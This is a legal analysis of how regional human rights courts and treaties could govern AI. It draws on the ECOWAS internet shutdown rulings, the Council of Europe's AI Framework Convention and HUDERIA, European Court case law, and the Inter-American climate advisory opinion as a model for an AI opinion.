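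The protocol also bars the Court from giving an opinion on a matter that the Commission is examining. A government might argue that the AI study therefore prevents an opinion on AI. The Court would probably reject the argument, since it went ahead with the climate request while the Commission was finishing its own climate study.

### Internet shutdowns at the ECOWAS Court

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a bloc that now has twelve members, has its own court in Abuja, Nigeria. Since 2005 the ECOWAS Court has heard human rights complaints as well as disputes about the bloc's rules, and it applies the African Charter. Individuals can go to it directly, without a special declaration from their government and without trying the national courts first.

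Togo, Nigeria and Senegal, the defendants in the ECOWAS Court's best-known digital cases, have never accepted individual complaints at the African Court. Someone in Lagos therefore cannot sue her government there, but she can take it to the ECOWAS Court. That court's judgments are legally binding, although governments have often failed to carry them out.

The Togolese case began in September 2017, when the government shut down the internet during mass protests against President Faure Gnassingbé, whose family had ruled since 1967. Amnesty International's Togolese branch, other organisations and a journalist complained that the shutdown had stopped them from working and publishing. The government replied that it had acted to protect national security, because messages online were inciting violence and the protests could have led to civil war.

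In June 2020 the judges held that Togo had violated freedom of expression under Article 9 of the Charter. They treated internet access as a "derivative" right that the law must protect, because people use the internet to exercise their freedom of expression, though they did not regard it as a fundamental right in the strict sense. A government may restrict access for national security only under a national law, and Togo could not point to one. The court ordered Togo to pay compensation, prevent further shutdowns and pass laws that protect freedom of expression.

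Nigeria blocked a single platform, suspending Twitter nationwide in June 2021, two days after Twitter removed a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari appeared to threaten separatists. The attorney general ordered the prosecution of people who kept using it. The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian NGO, and many individual Nigerians sued. Within weeks the court issued an interim order barring the government from prosecuting or harassing users. Nigeria lifted the ban in January 2022.

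The court gave judgment in July 2022 anyway. It extended its reasoning in the Togo case from the internet as a whole to one company's service, holding that access to Twitter was also a derivative right. As in the Togo case, no law allowed the government's action. The court found that Nigeria had violated the Charter and the International Covenant, and ordered it not to repeat the ban and to bring its laws and policies into line with freedom of expression.

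In June 2023, Senegal's authorities restricted social media and then mobile internet during deadly unrest after a court sentenced the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko to prison. They cut mobile internet again that summer after his arrest. The government cited hateful and subversive messages. ASUTIC, an association of Senegalese technology users, and its president, Ndiaga Gueye, challenged the restrictions before the ECOWAS Court, which ruled in May 2025 that they had violated freedom of expression.

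The African Commission had criticized shutdowns before any of these rulings. According to CIPESA, the Commission expressed concern in 2016 about governments that interrupted access to the internet or messaging services, and in its 2019 declaration it called on states not to "engage in or condone" such disruption. People who had been cut off later obtained binding judgments on shutdowns in the Togolese and Nigerian cases.

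The rulings would apply most directly to a government that blocked an AI service. Suppose that a week before an election, a ministry orders internet providers to block a chatbot because it is giving voters the wrong date. Millions of people may use the chatbot to find information and to write, so the court could treat access to it as a derivative right, as it did with Twitter. Although the ministry has a good reason, the government would probably lose if no law allowed the order.

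A regulator that wanted to take a dangerous model off the market would have the same problem. It would need a statute that gave it this power and set the conditions for using it. The shutdown cases therefore give a government that takes AI risks seriously a reason to legislate before it has to act in an emergency.

The ECOWAS Court has had fewer chances to decide what a law authorizing internet shutdowns may allow, because Togo and Nigeria lost their cases for lack of any legal basis. If a parliament let the interior minister block any online service whenever public order required it, the court would have to consider whether the power was too broad and whether each use of it was proportionate. The European Court's criticism of the vague Russian rules in *Glukhin* would be a natural guide.

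All three cases concern a state that interfered with people's communications. A person harmed by a private company's AI system would need a different precedent, such as SERAP's earlier ECOWAS Court case against Nigeria and several oil companies over oil pollution in the Niger Delta. In 2010 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the companies, but in 2012 it held Nigeria responsible for failing to make them prevent and repair the damage. Likewise, someone in Lagos unfairly rejected by a foreign lender's model would have to sue Nigeria and show that it had failed to regulate the lender.

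## The Council of Europe's AI treaty and the European Court's approach to AI

Europe already has the kind of treaty that the African Commission's drafters want, though it has not come into force. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council's member states negotiated the text with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico. No court will enforce the treaty, but the European Court of Human Rights could use it when interpreting the European Convention.

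### Duties from design to retirement

The treaty covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from planning to retirement. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) lists data collection, model building, testing and monitoring among the stages. If a ministry builds a model to detect benefit fraud, the ministry's duties begin before it chooses the training data and continue for as long as it uses the model.

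States must keep all this work consistent with the human rights obligations they already have. They must also put seven general principles into practice, among them equality, privacy, reliability and accountability for harm. The more concrete duties concern complaints and risk:

- documenting systems that could significantly affect human rights, and giving affected people enough information to contest a decision
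- letting those people complain to a competent authority
- trying to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine
- assessing and reducing risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use where appropriate
- considering whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban

The first of these goes further than the Inter-American Court did in *CAJAR*.

Governments keep a lot of freedom in how they carry out the treaty. Most articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law may be enough. According to the explanatory report, guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures can also count, and the treaty is intended to help states carry out their existing human rights obligations, not to create new ones. A country with a good data protection law might change very little after ratifying.

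### What states may leave out

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's cameras. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, those measures can be voluntary, but every state must address the risks.

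The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty to private companies, the European Union will do so through its 2024 AI Act, and Ukraine will take other, unspecified measures. A chatbot company could therefore face all the treaty's duties in Norway but perhaps only a voluntary code in Ukraine. However, a state may not use this choice to limit its existing human rights obligations, so Ukraine would still be bound by its positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights.

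States also need not apply the treaty to AI that protects their national security interests, but such work must still comply with international human rights law. An intelligence agency that used AI to search intercepted messages, for example, would remain subject to the rules in *Big Brother Watch*. Under the explanatory report, ordinary police work stays within the treaty unless national security is at stake. If burglary detectives and a counter-terrorism unit use the same face-matching software, the treaty covers the detectives' use of it. National defence is outside the treaty altogether.

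The last exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights. A company that trains a model in its own laboratory is normally outside the treaty, but the treaty may apply if the company tests the model on real job applicants. Once the company releases the model, its earlier design and development should also comply, according to the explanatory report.

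None of these gaps reduces states' obligations under the European Convention. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for government officials, explains that the Convention applies to AI in areas the new treaty leaves out and in member states that never join the treaty.

### The HUDERIA assessment

The committee that drafted the treaty also wrote HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee adopted it on 28 November 2024 as a non-binding aid to carrying out the treaty.

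HUDERIA has four parts. For example, a city that wanted software to rank families for child protection visits would first analyse the context, including what the software is for, whom it would affect and whether it is suitable at all. It would then consult parents, children and social workers. Next it would rate each possible harm by how serious and how likely it is, how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone. Wrongly separating a child from her parents would rate as serious and hard to reverse even if it happened rarely. Finally, the city would plan how to prevent or reduce the harms, and it would repeat the process when the software or its use changed.

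No state has to use HUDERIA, but a completed assessment could still matter in court, because due diligence depends on what a state knew or should have known. If the city's own assessment warned that the software overrated the risk in poor families and the city used it unchanged, the assessment would be very strong evidence against it. Some authorities may therefore avoid doing assessments, but they would then have trouble showing that the software was a proportionate choice.

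### One ratification out of five

According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the treaty had 21 signatories in late October 2026, and only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, a waiting period would keep the treaty from coming into force until April 2027.

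Fifteen member states of the Council of Europe have signed the treaty, including Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine, and the European Union signed on behalf of its 27 members, according to the European Court of Human Rights' staff. Of the Council's 46 members, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey are not covered by a signature. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have also signed. But until a state decides whether to ratify, its signature obliges it to do little more than avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

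Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will follow up on its implementation. Each state must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty. States that disagree about the treaty must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. A separate Council of Europe committee on digital technologies, which started work in January 2026, acts as the treaty's custodian, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

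The treaty gives individuals no international body to complain to. They depend on national oversight bodies, which each state must set up or designate and which must be independent and have adequate powers and resources. A country with a strong data protection authority could probably designate that authority. If a country's regulator never challenges the police, the Conference of the Parties could recommend improvements, but the government could ignore them.

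### How the treaty could reach the European Court

The European Court of Human Rights cannot rule that a state has broken the AI treaty. But it reads the European Convention in light of other international law and any emerging consensus among European states, and it has reversed its own case law on that basis.

It did so in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). In 1993 a union of Turkish municipal staff signed a collective agreement with the city of Gaziantep. The city did not honour it, the union sued, and Turkey's Court of Cassation held that the union had no authority to make such an agreement. State auditors then made the union's members pay back the extra income they had received.

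Article 11 of the Convention protects the right to form and join trade unions but does not mention collective bargaining. From the 1970s the Court refused to read a right to bargain into it, but in 2008 the Grand Chamber unanimously recognised one. It relied on treaties of the International Labour Organization, the practice of most European states and the European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty on social and economic rights. Turkey objected that it had never accepted the Charter's articles on organising and bargaining. The judges replied that a state need not have ratified every relevant text, as long as the texts showed "common ground in modern societies" on the precise point.

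A lawyer could use the same argument against Serbia, which has not signed the AI treaty. If a Serbian welfare office stopped a man's payments because of a score it would not explain, he could cite the treaty's rule on contesting decisions as evidence of what Europeans now consider fair. The judges could then interpret his right to a fair trial or to private life accordingly.

The argument is weaker than the one in *Demir and Baykara*, at least for now. The labour treaties had been in force for decades, and most European states already let public employees bargain. The AI treaty has one ratification, and many of its duties apply only "as appropriate". Serbia would also quote the explanatory report's statement that the treaty creates no new human rights obligations. But the Court cited non-binding guidelines in its facial recognition ruling, *Glukhin*, so it could cite the treaty before it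 comes into force. At present the treaty would more likely support a conclusion the judges reached on other grounds than decide a case by itself.

That could change as countries pass more laws on AI. The Council of Europe is already adopting more soft law. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page lists a September 2026 recommendation on AI and education and an October resolution of its Parliamentary Assembly on protecting workers.

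### Bårdsen's case-by-case approach

The Court's Vice-President, Arnfinn Bårdsen, wrote in *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, December 2025) that none of the Court's key judgments on digital technology concerned AI as such. He expected the judges to develop the law cautiously, one case at a time, with "no grand Master Plan". He said states would have to act first to make sure that AI does not harm human rights.

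His main reason is that a complaint reaches Strasbourg only after national authorities have applied their rules, so the Court cannot rule on AI developments in advance. He also relies on subsidiarity, which governments strengthened when they amended the Convention through Protocol 15, and on the limits of the Court's powers, since judges decide the complaints before them and have no mandate to draft a code.

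Bårdsen expects the Court to start by understanding the technology and then to build on its existing decisions on subjects such as online journalism, data transfers, elections and discrimination. Where those decisions don't settle a question, he expects the judges to apply the living instrument doctrine and look for an emerging consensus in national, European Union and international law. The AI treaty could contribute to that consensus.

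He describes AI as opaque, untrustworthy and potentially extremely intrusive, and he expects big companies and investors to control it, perhaps without effective public oversight.

### The case for moving faster

That last worry is also a reason to doubt whether states should go first, because if governments cannot supervise the companies properly, a court that waits for national law to work may wait a long time. Someone then has to suffer harm, discover that AI caused it and sue through every level of the national courts. Nikolay Glukhin waited almost four years after his arrest for a judgment, and Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez argue that the judgment left crucial questions unanswered.

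Waiting for consensus also favours the states that act first. In *S. and Marper*, Britain lost partly because most other states had already limited their DNA databases. If most governments adopt loosely regulated AI before the first case reaches the Court, their common practice could widen the margin of appreciation.

A good reply is that a general code for AI would probably become outdated faster than the detailed rules in *Big Brother Watch*. Those rules date only from 2021, but they already fit language models badly because they assume search terms and human analysts. Judges who had seen one system and heard one set of arguments could also write a rule that made little sense for the next.

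The Court could reduce the delay without writing broader judgments. Since 2021 it has given priority to "impact" cases, which include those on emerging human rights issues, and an early complaint about an AI decision ought to qualify. It could also say more about the questions a case raises. In *Glukhin*, for example, it could have explained what safeguards against false matches a lawful system needs, even though the match in that case was correct.

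### What the Court has done since

At a seminar for judges that the European Court of Human Rights held in January 2025, Judge Saadet Yüksel said that a case directly about AI was likely, and the Court's then President, Marko Bošnjak, mentioned interesting pending applications on new technology. The Court does not seem to have delivered a judgment on AI as such by the end of November 2026. Nor does it appear to have communicated such a case (asked a government to respond to the complaint) since Bårdsen wrote.

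The Court's one notable decision involving AI concerned its own proceedings and places no duty on any state. On 13 November 2026 the President barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants before the Court* (2026), she had used AI tools to draft her observations, which cited nonexistent cases and nonexistent paragraphs of real judgments. She called these "citation errors", but the judges found a pattern of substantive mistakes.

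A week later the Court's President, Mattias Guyomar, told a conference on digital justice that courts must protect people from arbitrariness and the misuse of power, "regardless of their source" (European Court of Human Rights, *President delivers closing remarks at conference on digital justice and fundamental rights*, 2026). The phrase is broad enough to include private companies, though a closing address is weak evidence of how he would vote.

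### Asking the Court through Protocol 16

Bårdsen expects some AI questions to reach the Grand Chamber as requests for advisory opinions under Protocol 16. A state that accepts the protocol names the high courts that may use it. While deciding a case, one of those courts can ask a question of principle about the Convention, giving its reasons and the facts of the case. If five judges accept the question, the Grand Chamber answers it, and the national court then decides the case.

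The opinion does not bind the national court. But the losing party can complain to Strasbourg afterwards, and the judges there are unlikely to abandon an opinion they have just given. This gives the national court a strong reason to follow it.

The procedure can be quick. France's Court of Cassation sent the first request in October 2018, about a couple whose twins were born to a surrogate mother in California. The Grand Chamber answered in April 2019 that the law must offer some way to recognise the child's legal relationship with the intended mother, such as adoption. The French court applied the opinion later that year.

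National courts can also decide a case without first asking the European Court. In April 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected a challenge by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net to rules that let a police database hold photographs suitable for facial recognition. According to the Council of Europe's list of national AI cases, the Conseil d'État found the system strictly necessary and proportionate. It could have asked the European Court first, and the Grand Chamber might then have dealt with facial recognition before the *Glukhin* judgment.

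Courts in the European Union may do better to refer a question to the Union's Court of Justice, whose answers are binding. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that court held that a woman who had been refused a cheap phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Protocol 16 is probably more useful for AI cases in countries outside the Union, such as Armenia, which has accepted the protocol and signed the AI treaty.

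For example, an Armenian agency might withdraw a widow's family benefit because purchased software marked her as a likely fraudster. The agency refuses to explain the score, saying that its contract with the supplier forbids it. When her appeal reaches the Court of Cassation in Yerevan, the judges could ask:

1. Does the right to a fair trial require the agency to give her, and the court, enough information to understand and challenge the score?
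2. Can a supplier's commercial secrecy justify withholding that information?
3. Must an official with the power to reject the score review it before the payments stop?

The Grand Chamber would probably accept the first two, because the widow's appeal depends on them and they resemble questions about undisclosed evidence that the Court has answered before. It could cite the AI treaty's rule on contesting decisions in its reply. It might be more careful with the third, because states could reasonably disagree about whether human review must come before the payments stop or can follow soon after.

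The answer would matter well beyond Armenia, because courts elsewhere treat these opinions as part of the Court's case law. But it would cover only the questions the widow's case raised, while an opinion from the Inter-American Court could deal with AI as a whole.

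## The Inter-American climate opinion as a model for an opinion on AI

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has already addressed a subject as broad as AI in a single opinion. Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 on the climate emergency, published in July 2025, covers what governments owe people, what they must require of companies and how judges should treat the evidence. The Court issued it at the request of two governments, so no victim had to bring a case first.

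### Two and a half years from request to opinion

Chile and Colombia filed their request on 9 January 2023. According to Climate Case Chart's *Request for an advisory opinion on the scope of the state obligations*, they asked about preventing climate damage, children's rights, access to the courts, the safety of environmental activists and cooperation between states. They linked the duty of prevention to the Paris Agreement and the scientific consensus against letting warming pass 1.5°C. The Court reworked their questions into three, on substantive rights, procedural rights and vulnerable groups.

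CEJIL, a human rights organisation that litigates across the region, gave the two governments technical support, coordinated consultations with more than 1,500 people and filed five briefs.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights counted 263 briefs from 613 participants. The participants included states, universities, communities and individuals, but only one company. In April and May 2024 the judges heard 185 delegations in Bridgetown, Brasília and Manaus. No earlier advisory proceeding had drawn as many participants.

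Fifteen months passed between the request and the first hearing, and more than eight between the last hearing and the start of deliberations in February 2025. The judges adopted the opinion on 29 May and published it on 3 July. They did not publish their separate opinions, including three partial dissents, until 18 September. One dissent argued that the Court's rules required it to publish the separate opinions with the majority's text.

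Argentina's request about the right to care, filed eleven days after the climate request, also took about two and a half years. At that pace, a request about AI filed in January 2027 would produce an opinion in mid-2029, when the systems witnesses described at the hearings would be long out of date. The judges would therefore do better to set out states' duties on AI than to describe the technology's capabilities.

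### Enhanced due diligence

The Court held that the climate emergency calls for *enhanced* due diligence, a stricter standard than the usual reasonable steps, because action is urgent, the effects are severe and the necessary response is complex. According to Verfassungsblog, the standard also varies with the particular risk, the vulnerability of the people exposed and the state of scientific and technological knowledge, so the same government measures could meet it in 2025 and fall short in 2030.

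The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the official summary of the opinion, lists nine elements. States must:

- identify the risks and assess them in depth
- take ambitious preventive measures
- use the best available science
- build human rights into every climate policy, so that the policy does not create new victims
- keep monitoring the effects of what they do
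- respect people's rights to information, participation and access to justice
- act transparently and account for the results
- regulate and supervise companies' own due diligence
- cooperate with other states, including on technology and finance

The duties concerning companies are fairly detailed. States must pass laws that make companies check for harm to human rights and the climate throughout their value chains, from suppliers to customers. They must make companies disclose their emissions and take steps to reduce them. They must also discourage greenwashing and undue corporate influence on politics and regulation. In *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, Celorio (2025) argues that the Court also gave businesses responsibilities of their own. The summary mostly presents these as things that states must require of companies, which is the safer reading, since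 nobody can sue a company at the Court.

Under the opinion, a state must hand over documents on request, but it must also produce the information people need, publish it regularly and counter climate disinformation in ways compatible with free expression. It must involve people in decisions and explain how it used their contributions. Because polluters often hold the evidence, judges should apply the rules of proof flexibly, if necessary by shifting the burden of proof to the stronger party.

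The judges disagreed about shifting the burden of proof. Hernández López (2025), the Court's president, accepted in her partial dissent, *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, that a judge may shift it in a particular case, with strict justification, but not as a general rule. Another dissenting opinion rejected even that, on the ground that every trial carries a risk of error and only an elected legislature should decide who bears it.

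### People harmed in another country

A state normally owes treaty rights to people on its own territory. The Court extended this in an earlier environmental opinion, OC-23/17, adopted in November 2017 at Colombia's request. If pollution crosses a border and violates someone's rights, the victim is under the jurisdiction of the state where the pollution started, provided that an activity on that state's territory caused the violation. The reasoning is that the state of origin controls the activity and can stop it, while the victim's own government cannot.

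Under OC-23/17, if a smelter in one country poisons a river that supplies a village in the next, the villagers can hold the smelter's state responsible, even if they have never been there. The climate opinion repeated this rule and added that damage to the climate always crosses borders. It also held that each state must let people who live abroad sue over such damage in its courts.

### The ban on irreversible damage

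States can usually agree to depart from a rule of international law, but not from a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, and any treaty that conflicts with one is void. The bans on genocide and torture are the usual examples. The majority held that the ban on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment is also a peremptory norm. Three judges in the majority gave examples in a joint opinion, including large-scale clearing of primary forest and widespread radioactive contamination.

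The majority reasoned that irreversible damage to the ecosystems people live in threatens human existence, and that nobody can enjoy any right on an uninhabitable planet. International law already forbids some violations absolutely, and those bans would lose their purpose if it did not also forbid destroying the conditions for life. The principle of effectiveness requires judges to interpret rights so that they work in practice, so the majority concluded that the ban on destroying those conditions must be peremptory too.

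Hernández López replied that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm becomes peremptory only when the international community of states as a whole recognises it as one that allows no exceptions. She found no such recognition, since even the Paris Agreement leaves governments wide discretion. Environmental law also works by balancing, so an impact assessment can allow some damage for a good reason, whereas the ban on torture has no exceptions.

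She also pointed out that in a 2023 judgment about pollution from a metal works at La Oroya, Peru, the Court had referred only to the "progressive recognition" of such a ban. Eighteen months later the majority declared it an existing norm. She would have accepted that environmental duties are owed to all states, which lets any state object to a breach but does not void treaties.

Her argument seems legally stronger, because the majority showed why such a norm would be desirable and logical but not that states had agreed to it. If later judges accept the finding, then according to the three concurring judges, no state could escape the ban by objecting to it, and no arbitration tribunal could penalise a state for protecting the climate when a foreign investor sued. A government that rejects the finding would still owe the duties of due diligence, which do not depend on it.

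### Whether the opinion binds anyone

The Court's own view of the climate opinion's legal force rests on conventionality control, its doctrine that national authorities must apply the American Convention as the Court interprets it. In the opinion, the Court told those authorities to apply the standards in its case law and "in particular, in this Advisory Opinion". It added that these standards apply to every state in the inter-American system, because they also derive from the American Declaration and the Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS). That would include the United States and Canada.

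The opposite view starts from the Convention's text, which obliges states to comply with judgments in cases to which they are parties, whereas an advisory proceeding has no parties. The Court said in its first advisory opinion, in 1982, that such opinions lack the binding force of judgments. Nobody can claim compensation under one, and the Court does not monitor whether states comply. *A expansão da jurisdição da Corte Interamericana de Direitos Humanos* (Lima and Felippe, 2021) describes the Court as expanding its jurisdiction through advisory opinions.

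Lexxion, a legal publisher, takes the middle position that the Court's advisory opinions do not bind as judgments do, but that national authorities in the region must consider its interpretation when they act. This is probably the best description for states that have ratified the Convention. The Court's stronger claim is partly circular, because it relies on a doctrine that the Court created. The claim is weaker still for the United States and Canada, which never ratified the Convention on which the doctrine depends.

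Whether or not an advisory opinion is itself binding, the duties it describes come from binding treaties. Governments can learn from the opinion how the judges will read those treaties in the next case, which may come soon, as the history of OC-23/17 shows.

Rossi (2026) explains in *De la justicia social a la justicia climática* that a 1988 protocol to the Convention includes the right to a healthy environment but does not let individuals bring complaints about it to the Commission or the Court. In the 2017 opinion, the Court treated it as a separate right under the Convention itself. In February 2020, it applied that right in a judgment against Argentina, where cattle belonging to outsiders had damaged the land of indigenous communities. In 2023, it found Peru responsible for failing to supervise the polluters at La Oroya. Neither country had asked for the opinion, and a government that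 had dismissed it as mere advice would have been badly prepared for either case.

### What national courts have done with it

The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, an environmental group that filed a brief in the climate proceedings, keeps a list of court decisions that refer to the recent international climate opinions. The September 2026 version of its list, *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court*, describes nine decisions. Eight cite OC-32/25, and five of those eight are from Latin America.

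The opinion's clearest effect was in Costa Rica. Mario Peña Chacón challenged a decree on environmental impact assessments because it did not require developers to consider climate change. The government replied that it could not assess individual projects until it had land-use plans and local data. In June 2026 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that missing data did not excuse the state. It cited the opinion for the enhanced due diligence standard and gave the government eighteen months to write the rules. An agency would be making much the same defence if it used untested software and argued that nobody had the data to test it.

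Colombian judges were the quickest to use the opinion. Eighteen days after its publication, the Administrative Court of Santander relied on it in recognising a high-altitude wetland as a holder of rights and prohibiting new mining licences there. In August 2025, a federal court in Porto Alegre, Brazil, drew on it when suspending the environmental licences of a coal mine and power plant until the licensing process took the climate into account.

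Other courts gave the opinion less weight. Mexico's Supreme Court cited it as persuasive authority in February 2026, in a case about a neglected national park, and ordered a retrial. In Chile, one of the two countries that had requested the opinion, the Constitutional Court dismissed on procedural grounds a challenge to a law on permits three weeks after the opinion's publication. Only the dissenting judges relied on the opinion.

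European judges have also cited the Inter-American climate opinion, although it interprets a treaty that does not bind their countries. The European Court of Human Rights cited it in a case about Norwegian oil licences, as did a court in The Hague in a ruling on Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. In June 2026 a Paris court cited it, along with two other international opinions, in a case against the oil company TotalEnergies. The court ordered the company to include emissions from its wider value chain in its risk plan but declined to dictate how it should manage the risks.

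The list probably overstates the opinion's influence, because it leaves out any court that ignored it. Most of these judges also relied on their own constitutions or on other treaties, and some might have reached the same result without the opinion. The Costa Rican ruling is better evidence of its influence, since the chamber turned a standard from the opinion into an order with a deadline. An opinion on AI would probably have the same uneven effect, with strong results where national judges already accept the Court's authority.

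### Who could ask about AI

Any OAS member could send the Court a request about AI, and so could the Inter-American Commission, which has requested opinions on other subjects. The Commission is well placed to do so because its Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression is already working on AI standards. A joint request from two or more governments would carry more political weight. Costa Rica and Uruguay are plausible candidates, because Costa Rican courts take the Court's opinions seriously and Uruguay has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. A government that relies on police databases might hesitate to ask, since the Court's answer would apply to it too.

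Nobody seems to have asked the Inter-American Court for an advisory opinion on AI. The Court's list of advisory proceedings contained no such request in November 2025, and there has been no sign of one since.

Two other requests show what the Court is willing to consider. In November 2022 Mexico asked about private arms companies and their effects on human rights, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Función Consultiva*, a chapter of its 2023 report, lists the request among those it was processing. Mexico's question is close to one about AI developers because it concerns private companies whose products cause harm, often far from where they are made. In December 2024 Guatemala asked about the legal status of democracy, a subject at least as vague as AI, and that request was still before the Court in April 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Question of Democracy Before the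 Inter-American Court* (2026).

The drafters would have to choose which rights to ask about. The majority in the climate opinion recognised nature as a holder of rights, as well as a new right to a healthy climate, which it derived from the right to a healthy environment. Hernández López objected to both, because in her view judges may develop a treaty but may not change what states agreed to. A new "right to safe AI" would invite the same objection, and there would be no comparable older right to derive it from.

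The safer course is to rely on rights the Court already enforces, such as fair procedure, privacy and the right to control one's personal data, which it recognised in the Colombian case *CAJAR*. CELE, a research centre in Buenos Aires, has published a survey of the inter-American standards relevant to emerging technologies, including AI, which would help with the drafting.

### Four questions for the Court

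A request might ask:

1. What must a state do before and while a public authority uses AI to help decide about a person's liberty, benefits or legal status?
2. What must a state require of companies that develop, sell or operate AI systems on its territory, including companies based abroad?
3. What must a state tell a person affected by such a decision, and who must prove how the system reached its result?
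4. When does a state owe duties to people in other countries whom an AI system run from its territory has harmed?

The climate reasoning fits the first question well. A prison service that wanted software to recommend prisoners for parole could follow most of the nine elements unchanged. It would assess the risks, test the software, including for worse treatment of poorer prisoners, and repeat the tests after each update. It is less clear whether the "enhanced" standard would apply. The Court justified that standard by the urgency, severity and complexity of a global emergency. A wrong parole score is severe for the prisoner, but it is not such an emergency. The judges might require only ordinary due diligence, or they might raise the standard because prisoners are vulnerable and cannot choose another prison service.

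The climate opinion also covers part of the second question, since its duties extend to companies based or operating in a state's territory. The Court could require a state to make foreign companies check their hiring software for discrimination if they sell it to local employers. For AI, the duty to discourage greenwashing would become rules against exaggerated claims about a system's accuracy or safety.

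The climate opinion's approach to disclosure is harder to apply to AI. A regulator can add up a company's greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes and compare them with last year's. The harms from AI have no common unit, so a false arrest, a lost pension and a faked video cannot be added together. The Court would have to require separate information for each kind of use, such as error rates for face matching and the number of successful appeals against benefit decisions.

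The climate opinion would add most to existing law on the third question. In *CAJAR* the Court let people see the data a state holds on them but did not require the state to explain how software used it. The climate opinion requires states to produce information that does not yet exist, which for AI could include a record of how a system was tested. Its approach to evidence suits AI even better. If a welfare office stops a woman's payments because of a score, she cannot inspect the model but the office can, so judges could require the office to show that the score was reliable.

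The dissents suggest how to word this part of the request. Hernández López would let a judge with good reasons shift the burden in a particular case, so the Court would be more likely to agree if asked about that narrower power than about a general rule. The bench will have changed by 2029, but later judges may well disagree in similar ways.

On the fourth question, it is easier to apply the rule from OC-23/17 to AI than to prove causation. Suppose a lender's model, run from Chile, wrongly rejects thousands of loan applicants in Uruguay because of their surnames. Chile controls the activity, the harm occurs abroad and the model caused it directly, so the case resembles the smelter on the river. Suppose instead that criminals in Panama use a Chilean voice-cloning service to cheat a Uruguayan pensioner. Chile could have regulated the service, but the criminals chose to commit the fraud. The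 Court would have to decide whether their choice breaks the causal link or whether it is enough that Chile should have foreseen the misuse.

The climate opinion is a less useful model for an opinion on AI than it seems. Judges can presume that emissions contribute to warming because every tonne does, wherever it comes from, but they have no comparable reason to presume that a given AI service contributed to a given fraud.

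The climate opinion already covers one part of the AI industry without a new advisory request. Under the opinion, states must assess the climate effects of any project that could generate significant emissions before they approve it. A large data centre that runs on gas-fired electricity would seem to qualify, whether or not it is used for AI.

### Agreed science and an agreed goal

The judges were able to rely mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the facts, because governments widely recognise its reports as representative and rigorous. The panel has assessed the research since 1988. The nearest equivalents for AI are much younger. An international group of experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty governments, published its first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. In August of that year, the United Nations General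 Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI.

The Court gave seven criteria for the best available science, including that the work should be up to date, follow peer-reviewed methods, state its uncertainties and draw accurate conclusions from the data. The expert reports on AI can meet several of these criteria, but the evidence they rely on often cannot, because companies hold much of it and may have replaced a model since it was tested.

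Another criterion is that others can verify and reproduce the work from published data and models, but the Court limited this to data and models that are not confidential. The exception matters little in climate science, where most data are public. If a court applied the same wording to AI, companies could withhold most of what an independent scientist would need.

The Court could already require the best available science for AI systems whose errors can be measured. Anyone with a set of labelled photographs can measure how often face-matching software picks the wrong person, and an auditor can compare a benefit model's predictions with what happened later. Experts disagree much more about what the most capable general-purpose models might do in a few years, and deferring to science would not tell the judges which experts to believe.

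A separate problem is that AI has no agreed goal. Chile and Colombia could refer to 1.5°C, a goal that nearly every government had accepted in the Paris Agreement. No treaty contains a comparable figure for AI, such as a maximum error rate for policing software or a limit on how capable a model may be.

The Court's approach to national climate targets offers a partial model for AI. It told each state to set its own emissions target, as ambitious as possible, in a binding law with deadlines, and to strengthen it over time. Judges could likewise tell each state to set its own legal limits for high-risk AI, explain them and tighten them as testing improves. A court could then rule against a state for setting no limits or for failing to keep to them. It could not easily rule that the limits were too weak, whereas it can rule against a climate target that falls far short of the country's share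 of a global goal.

A government worried about the most extreme risks might want to add a fifth question, asking whether a peremptory norm also forbids building AI that could irreversibly endanger humanity. The majority's argument would fit in form, since extinction would end every right just as an uninhabitable planet would. But the argument depends on a factual premise that climate science supplied and AI research has not settled, and states show even less sign of agreement on AI than Hernández López found for the environment. The question would also probably divide the Court and distract from its answers to the other four. It would be better to ask what a state must do when experts disagree about whether a disaster is likely but agree that it could not be undone.

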